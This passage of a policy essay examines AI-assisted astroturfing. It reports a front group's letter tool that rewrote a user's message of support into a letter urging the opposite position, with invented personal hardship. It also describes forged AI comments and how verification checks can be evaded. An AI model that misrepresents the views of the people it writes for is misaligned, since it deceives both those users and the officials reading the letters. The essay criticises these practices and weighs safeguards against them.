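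Surveys of people who leave a group would miss much of the effect, because someone who joined the copy, or assumed that nobody else cared, may never have been on the real group's list. Researchers would also need to count new recruits and ask people in the same towns which groups they had heard of and which they thought they had joined.

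## Exposure, disclosure and identity checks

A company that sponsors a civic group can't stop people from looking into the group. Anyone can check the address on the group's website or fill in its online form to see what the form produces. In 2026, people in California and Tennessee did this with Neighbors for Strong Communities, which then closed one form and deleted a campaign from its site.

### Neighbors for Strong Communities

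The group's founders incorporated it in June 2026. Its website listed no founders, directors or funders, and its address was a private mailbox at a UPS shop in Santa Monica. In August it texted Californians to warn that Paramount might leave the state and take thousands of jobs with it unless Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, settled a lawsuit. Bonta and 11 others had sued to block Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery.

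The group's website offered to help people write to Bonta. Rachel Antell, a documentary researcher who opposes the merger, tried it on 20 August and described the result in The Contrarian. She typed one sentence thanking Bonta for trying to block the merger. The software produced a letter in her name that urged him to drop his opposition and described a time when she couldn't find steady work. She had not mentioned any trouble finding work. The site let users review a letter before sending it, but someone in a hurry might have sent it unread.

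Tanner Kelly, a co-founder of the group, also founded Influent, the AI company whose software produced the letters. He calls them "AI-assisted" and says the software helps people tell their real stories. He also says the campaign was independent of Paramount, but he wouldn't say who paid for it. Warner Bros. Discovery denied funding the texts, and Paramount did not comment. People received the texts the same week Paramount went to federal court to demand a $1.88 billion bond from the Writers Guild and the states. That timing fits a campaign coordinated with Paramount, but an ally following the news could have picked the same week.

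After Antell's article appeared, Kelly wrote to her that thousands of real Californians had taken part, and that she had knowingly given a contrary answer to a group with a clear position. The second point is partly reasonable, since a union's form letter also has a prewritten conclusion, but a union doesn't usually ask members for their own words and then reverse their meaning. Kelly admitted that her test had "uncovered something that should not have happened" and said the group had strengthened its safeguards.

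Antell reported in a second article for The Contrarian that the form was closed by 10 September. She found no notice on the site asking earlier users to check what the software had written for them. A single test can't show how many other letters the software had changed, but the group has records that could. The form closed about six months before the states' lawsuit was due for trial in March 2027.

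Antell had also noticed an earlier campaign on the group's site supporting Flock Safety, which sells AI-powered licence plate cameras. People in Knoxville, Tennessee, had received texts from "Knox County Neighbors for Strong Communities", and residents traced the sender to an address in Washington, D.C., and a California phone number. When Antell checked the site again two days later, the Flock campaign was gone. In *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, Sledge (2026) reported for The Intercept that the group had helped Flock as Knoxville residents turned against the cameras.

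The Knoxville texts led to a questionnaire about surveillance. According to one resident whom Antell cites, it offered people whose answers favoured the cameras a message to the county commission in their name, but gave people who were opposed or undecided no such option. A form like that misleads officials even if every letter is honest. If 1,000 people answered and 300 liked the cameras, commissioners could receive 300 letters in favour and none against.

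### Why Knox County dropped Flock

Shortly before his term ended in August, Glenn Jacobs, the Republican mayor of Knox County, announced that he was cancelling the county's Flock contract, according to Tennessee Lookout. Direct Message News' *Knox County cancelled a Flock Safety contract* (2026) says the county had paid more than 2 million dollars by then. It also says the campaign for the cameras collapsed when residents spotted an AI-generated hand with six fingers.

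Jacobs had reasons for getting rid of the cameras other than the exposure of the texts. In The Blaze's *What the Flock?* (mid-August 2026), he called the cameras a dire threat to privacy and said that the more he researched them, the more he disliked them. He objected that police could search weeks of people's movements without a warrant, and that neither Tennessee nor the federal government had rules for this.

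He was also under open pressure from the other side. Americans for Prosperity's *Tell Knox County Commissioners* is a letter-writing page from a national conservative group that campaigned under its own name. It urged the commissioners to end the contract. (It also told people that Flock keeps their data indefinitely, whereas Jacobs himself gave a period of 30 days or more, so a group can be open about who it is and still get its facts wrong.)

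Flock was losing contracts in many other places too. Axios' *Flock camera backlash adds fuel to midterm anti-AI frenzy* (2026) reported in August that municipalities across the country had moved to cut ties with the company, amid reports of police officers misusing the technology. Griffin's *Flock cameras divide Tennessee governments, residents over privacy* (2026) reported that a commissioner in Sullivan County, also in Tennessee, told a public meeting that Flock's chief executive deserved to be hanged for treason. By early October, five cities and counties in Northern Kentucky had ended or paused their dealings with Flock.

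Knox County might well have dropped Flock even if nobody had traced the texts. Exposure probably helped by making it harder for anyone to claim that the neighbours wanted the cameras. To judge how much it helped, we would need to know how commissioners viewed the messages before and after residents identified the sender.

The exposure also depended on mistakes. The group used a phone number from the wrong state and software that reversed a user's opinion, and someone failed to catch a picture of a hand with six fingers. A more careful sponsor would have avoided these mistakes, and we don't know how many sponsors have.

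### Signals that are hard to fake

Officials could also look for signs of support that a real group can produce easily and a sponsor can't. Economists call these costly signals. An email is a poor signal because either one can send it with almost no effort.

Attendance is better evidence of public support than emails are. In August 2026 Mary Gibson, a shepherd, organized an event on police surveillance called "Popsicles for Privacy" in Madison County, North Carolina. By her account, about 30 people came, including a county commissioner who works for the local sheriff (Atlanta Community Press Collective, 2026). Thirty emails would hardly have impressed him, but he could see that 30 people had given up their evening, and in a county of about 20,000 he probably recognized some of them.

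A sponsor could buy the same attendance fairly cheaply. Gibson's event lasted two and a half hours, so 30 people would have cost about 2,600 dollars at the 35 dollars an hour that an artist paid for a sign-holder in Budapest. That is roughly 0.1 per cent of what Knox County had paid Flock. Hiring 30 people whom a commissioner knows would be harder, but this matters much less in a big city.

The best-known example is from New Orleans, where Entergy, the local electricity company, wanted the city council to approve a gas power plant. In 2018 The Lens, a local news site, revealed that actors had been paid 60 dollars to attend council meetings in matching shirts in support of the plant, and up to 200 dollars to speak. Entergy said a subcontractor had hired them without its knowledge. The council fined the company 5 million dollars but let the plant go ahead, even though the scheme had been exposed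 about as fully as such schemes ever are.

Dues are weaker evidence of real membership than they seem. A sponsor that secretly pays dues of 20 dollars a year for each of 1,000 members spends 20,000 dollars, but the money goes to a group it controls and can still fund that group's work. Dues are good evidence only if an outsider can confirm that many different people paid from their own accounts, and a real group may hesitate to show anyone its payment records.

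Named local leaders are useful because people can ask them questions and remember the answers, but they may be repeating someone else's words. In May 2026 Kevin Drohan, a police captain in Newport, Kentucky, made the case for Flock cameras to his city's commissioners. Emails obtained by WVXU for *How Flock Safety broke into Northern Kentucky* (2026) show that he closely followed notes from the company, which sent him more talking points afterwards. Drohan said the notes helped him give accurate answers. He had tested the cameras and may have believed everything he said, but the commissioners were hearing the company's case from someone they trusted more than a salesman.

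A long record is hard to produce quickly, so a group's age is one test of whether it is real. Neighbors for Strong Communities was a few months old when it spoke for California's workers, and a reporter could have found this out in minutes. But the test also counts against any real association that formed last month to fight a sudden plan. A patient sponsor can get around it by taking over an old group, or by founding several now and having software write their newsletters until it needs one of them.

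No single signal shows whether a group's support is real, but a large mismatch between signals can be revealing. Kelly claimed thousands of participants, but only a handful of people came to the group's press conference, according to Antell. Antell also says that more than 5,600 people signed the opposing side's letter and that some of them rallied outside Warner's headquarters. But people who click on a form may hold the view sincerely, and most would never attend a press conference.

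### When exposure hurts honest groups

People who learn that one citizens' group was fake may start to doubt others. In Edward Walker and Andrew Le's survey experiment, *Poisoning the Well* (2023), participants read about an advocacy group. Learning that it had a hidden sponsor lowered their trust in both that group and advocacy groups generally.

Research on misinformation suggests the same. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested common remedies, such as fact-checks and media-literacy tips, on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The remedies made people more sceptical of both false and true claims, and don't seem to have made them much better at telling the two apart.

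Neither study measured whether a real association lost members. Trust measured in a survey may recover within days, and people who know a group personally may not change their minds about it. Still, a small effect could matter because so many groups would share it. Suppose a town has 50 associations that each recruit 100 people a year, and the exposure of one fake group puts off 2% of those recruits. Together the associations would lose 100 recruits, which could be more than the fake group ever attracted.

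Exposure might also hurt the sponsor. In an earlier experiment, *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (2007), Michael Pfau and colleagues found that exposing a front group damaged the image of the company behind it. But if reporters can show that a group is fake and can't name its sponsor, honest groups may lose trust while the sponsor is unharmed. A sponsor that mainly wants the public to stop listening to tenants' associations could even benefit when its own fake one is exposed.

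Companies and their allies can also accuse real groups of being fake. Flock's chief executive claimed that the company was under "coordinated attack" from activist groups that wanted to defund the police, and later apologized. 404 Media, a technology news site, reports that think tanks, Flock's investors and parts of the conservative press have since portrayed the movement against its cameras as Chinese propaganda. Such accusations become more believable as reporters uncover more front groups, and a small group can't easily prove that it has no secret Chinese funding.

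### Disclosing who pays

Laws that make groups name their funders spare reporters some of this work. In the United States, committees that campaign in elections generally have to report their donors, but many non-profits that lobby or run advertisements about policy don't have to. Neighbors for Strong Communities could therefore text people about a lawsuit without saying who paid.

Disclosure also has to reach people when they need it. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition named OpenAI in state filings but left the company out of some of its emails. A line in the message, such as "Paid for by Flock Safety", would help a busy commissioner more than a database she has to search. The line wouldn't help if it named only an innocuous-sounding non-profit that the money had passed through, so a good rule has to require naming the original source.

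Independent groups have strong reasons to fear some disclosure rules. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state, who could lose their jobs or face violence if they were identified. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the group could keep the list private. In 2021 the court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the attorney general. The state had promised to keep the names confidential but had accidentally published some of them. The sister foundation of Americans for Prosperity helped bring the case.

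A high threshold would avoid much of this harm. If groups had to name only donors who gave more than, say, $50,000, the public would learn about most corporate sponsors, while a teacher who gives $20 to an unpopular cause would stay anonymous. A sponsor could split its gift among several shell companies to avoid disclosure, though that would leave more records for an investigator to find.

### California's bot law

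California has had a law against deceptive bots since July 2019. The law defines a bot as an online account that runs almost entirely without a person. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence a vote in an election.

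The law barely applies to civic front groups. A board's vote on furnaces isn't an election, and neither is an attorney general's decision to settle a lawsuit. Antell's letter would also have come from a person's own email account, after she pressed a button. The law is much better suited to a fake voter who argues with real ones on social media shortly before an election than to a letter-writing service.

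### What SB 1159 changes

SB 1159, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, deals directly with public bodies. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026). No legislator in either house voted against it in the final votes.

The final text of the law excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from the definition of a "person" or a "member of the public" under seven California statutes, including those on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. An AI agent therefore can't request records or comment on a rule in its own right. The committee noted in June that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so it was unclear how much the law would change.

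The law protects people who use AI in their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". It does not say how much is ordinary. One polished letter about a planning application is clearly fine and 10,000 are clearly not, but a reporter who uses an AI agent to request the same record from all 58 counties can't be sure whether the law protects that.

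A company run by AI apparently still counts as a person, because the definitions include corporations and associations regardless of who makes their decisions. An association with three human directors who approve whatever a program proposes could comment as before. Two arguments against this reading seem weak. The law's opening findings refer to "legally recognized entities capable of genuine participation in democratic governance", and a lawyer could argue that an association run by software isn't capable of this. The public-records section also excludes "other nonhuman entities", a phrase that an earlier version used more widely, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. But the same section lists corporations as persons, so a court would be unlikely to read it as excluding them.

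The most useful part for independent groups is probably a short new section that bans anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person submitted something to a government agency. It covers a sponsor who has AI write letters and signs them with strangers' names. But the section sets no penalty of its own and applies only when AI is used. CiviClick, the company behind the South Coast emails, says AI didn't write them. If that's true, the ban might not apply to a similar campaign, even if every supposed sender denied taking part.

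The law probably wouldn't apply to Neighbors for Strong Communities' letters either. If Antell had pressed Send, a natural person would have submitted the letter. The law's test is whether someone took part, but the problem with her letter was that the software had made up her reasons.

### The dispute over the bill

California's cities and counties supported the bill. Their associations argued that AI had made it easier than ever to misrepresent public opinion, and that automated messages could overwhelm staff and crowd out real residents. They cited the South Coast case, saying "many" people in the district's audit knew nothing about the emails sent in their names. Only three people said so. That is a weak basis for a law, but the associations' concern about staff time doesn't depend on it.

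Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill, objecting that it gave officials no clear criteria for deciding whether a comment came from a machine. To find out, officials might have to question the sender, even though California's open-meeting law for local bodies lets people comment under an alias and without an address. The First Amendment Coalition also feared that an agency could avoid an awkward records request by declaring that an AI had sent it. Both groups said agencies could already push back against excessive requests.

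Amendments in June met part of this objection by protecting people who write with AI, including people with disabilities, but they didn't specify how an official would tell these people from machines. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, the bill's author, had told an earlier hearing that "there's nothing to enforce in the bill", according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public meetings. He meant that it only clarified whom the laws on participation were for. But officials still have to identify machines before they can ignore them, and an official who wants to ignore a critic can now claim that the critic is a machine.

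A second new law, AB 1821, gives agencies ten business days instead of ten calendar days to decide on a records request. The longer deadline slows everyone down a little, but it doesn't require a clerk to judge who is human.

### Three ways to check a comment

Public bodies can check the text, the sender's consent, or whether the sender is a distinct human being.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Who may lose out |
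|---|---|---|---|
| AI-text detection | Letters that software wrote | Forgeries by people or templates | People who need AI to write, and people flagged by mistake |
| Confirmation email | Letters in the name of someone who never agreed | Invented people whose mailboxes the sender controls | People without email, or who miss the message |
| Proof-of-personhood credential | One operator posing as thousands | Hired people and rented credentials | People without papers or a suitable phone, and people who fear identification |

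SB 1159 lets agencies look for AI with a "disclosure verification tool", which AI companies must provide for free so that anyone can check whether their systems made a piece of content. The tool relies on hidden markers that the companies must put in images, video and audio, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). It could help detect a fake speaker on a video call, but written comments carry no such marker, and Cabaldon acknowledged that text was harder to verify.

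Other software estimates from a text's style whether AI wrote it. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven early detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61 per cent as AI-written. Detectors have since improved. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) found that the best commercial one almost never mistook longer human-written passages for AI writing, but many public comments are only a few lines long.

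Even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't distinguish forged letters from letters that real people drafted with a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 real residents write to a board, 300 of them using a chatbot, and a sponsor adds 200 forged letters written by software. The detector flags 500 letters, and 60 per cent of them come from real residents. Someone who can't hold a pen or writes poor English is more likely to be flagged than a retired lawyer. If the sponsor pays a person to write the forged letters instead, the detector misses all 200 and still flags the 300 from residents.

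An agency can avoid this by emailing the supposed sender a confirmation link and counting the comment only after that person clicks it. This would have stopped most of the forgeries in North Carolina and the Bay Area, where the campaigns used real people's names without their knowledge, if the forged emails gave those people's true addresses. It would do much less against a sender who invents people and creates a mailbox for each, because software can click the links too.

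The timing of a confirmation request matters a great deal. When the South Coast district wrote to 172 people long after they had supposedly sent comments, only five replied. If it had rejected every comment whose sender didn't reply, it would have lost 97 per cent of those people's comments, genuine or not. A confirmation link sent within a minute of the comment would do much better, but would still lose some people who share an address or use a library computer.

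A proof-of-personhood credential is a digital token which shows that its holder is a real person without showing who she is. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe how one could work:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and puts a secret key on her phone.
2. When she comments on a rule, the phone proves that it holds a valid key without revealing which one.
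3. The phone also produces a code for that rule. If she comments twice, the codes match and staff can count her once.
4. For a different rule the phone produces a different code, so nobody can link her comments.

This would stop one student from posing as millions of people, but it wouldn't stop a sponsor from renting people's credentials. If people charged 10 dollars each, 20,000 comments would cost 200,000 dollars. Each comment would cost 20 times the 50 cents or so that the broadband campaign paid per fake comment in 2017, but a company with enough at stake could still afford it.

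Privacy also depends on the issuer. At the meeting in Newport, one resident feared that camera data would help federal agencies track immigrants or people seeking reproductive healthcare. An immigrant with the same fear is unlikely to show her papers to a government office to get permission to comment. The best-known private issuer, World, scans irises, which some people can't or won't allow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company behind World, so a public body that relied on it would give a business tied to him a part in deciding who can comment on AI rules.

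If Antell had sent her letter without reading it closely, it could have passed both a confirmation email and a personhood check. Only an AI-text detector might have flagged it, but it might also have flagged honest letters that people drafted with a chatbot. To catch invented reasons, someone has to ask the senders what they think.

An agency could check for false letters by phoning a small random sample of senders, asking what they had wanted to say, and comparing their answers with the letters. If one letter in ten is false and 20 people answer, the chance of reaching at least one person named on a false letter is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. With 50 answers it is over 99 per cent. Nobody would have to prove anything before commenting, and people could decline the call. The method works less well if the people named on false letters are harder to reach than other senders.

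### When the checks shut out real groups

A council tired of fake groups might hear only from registered organizations with named directors, audited accounts and several years of activity. Neighbors for Strong Communities was incorporated, so it would have met at least one of these conditions, while Gibson's popsicle evening might have met none.

Paperwork also takes a larger share of a small group's income. If compliance cost 3,000 dollars a year in fees and legal help, it would use up at least 4 per cent of what The Midas Project said it took in, but only 0.03 per cent of the 10 million dollars that OpenAI pledged to its child-safety campaign. A sponsor can hire someone to fill in the forms, but volunteers would have to do it in the evenings they now spend campaigning.

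Officials may also apply the rules selectively. Authoritarian governments can use state registration to refuse groups they dislike, and they can use rules meant to reveal hidden sponsors in the same way. In 2012 Russia began requiring groups that received foreign money and took part in loosely defined political activity to register as "foreign agents". They later had to print the label on everything they published. In December 2021 the country's Supreme Court closed Memorial, mainly for failing to use the label. Memorial had documented Soviet repression for three decades and was one of Russia's most respected independent groups.

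Democracies can reduce this danger by placing the heaviest duties on bulk senders. After the 2017 net neutrality comments, the New York attorney general recommended that advocacy groups and their vendors get people's clear consent before filing in their names. A rule could require anyone who submits more than, say, 1,000 messages to keep proof that each person approved the text and to name the client who paid. A union submitting 5,000 signatures would have some extra work, though it already knows its members. A resident sending one letter would have no forms to fill in and could still sign with an alias.
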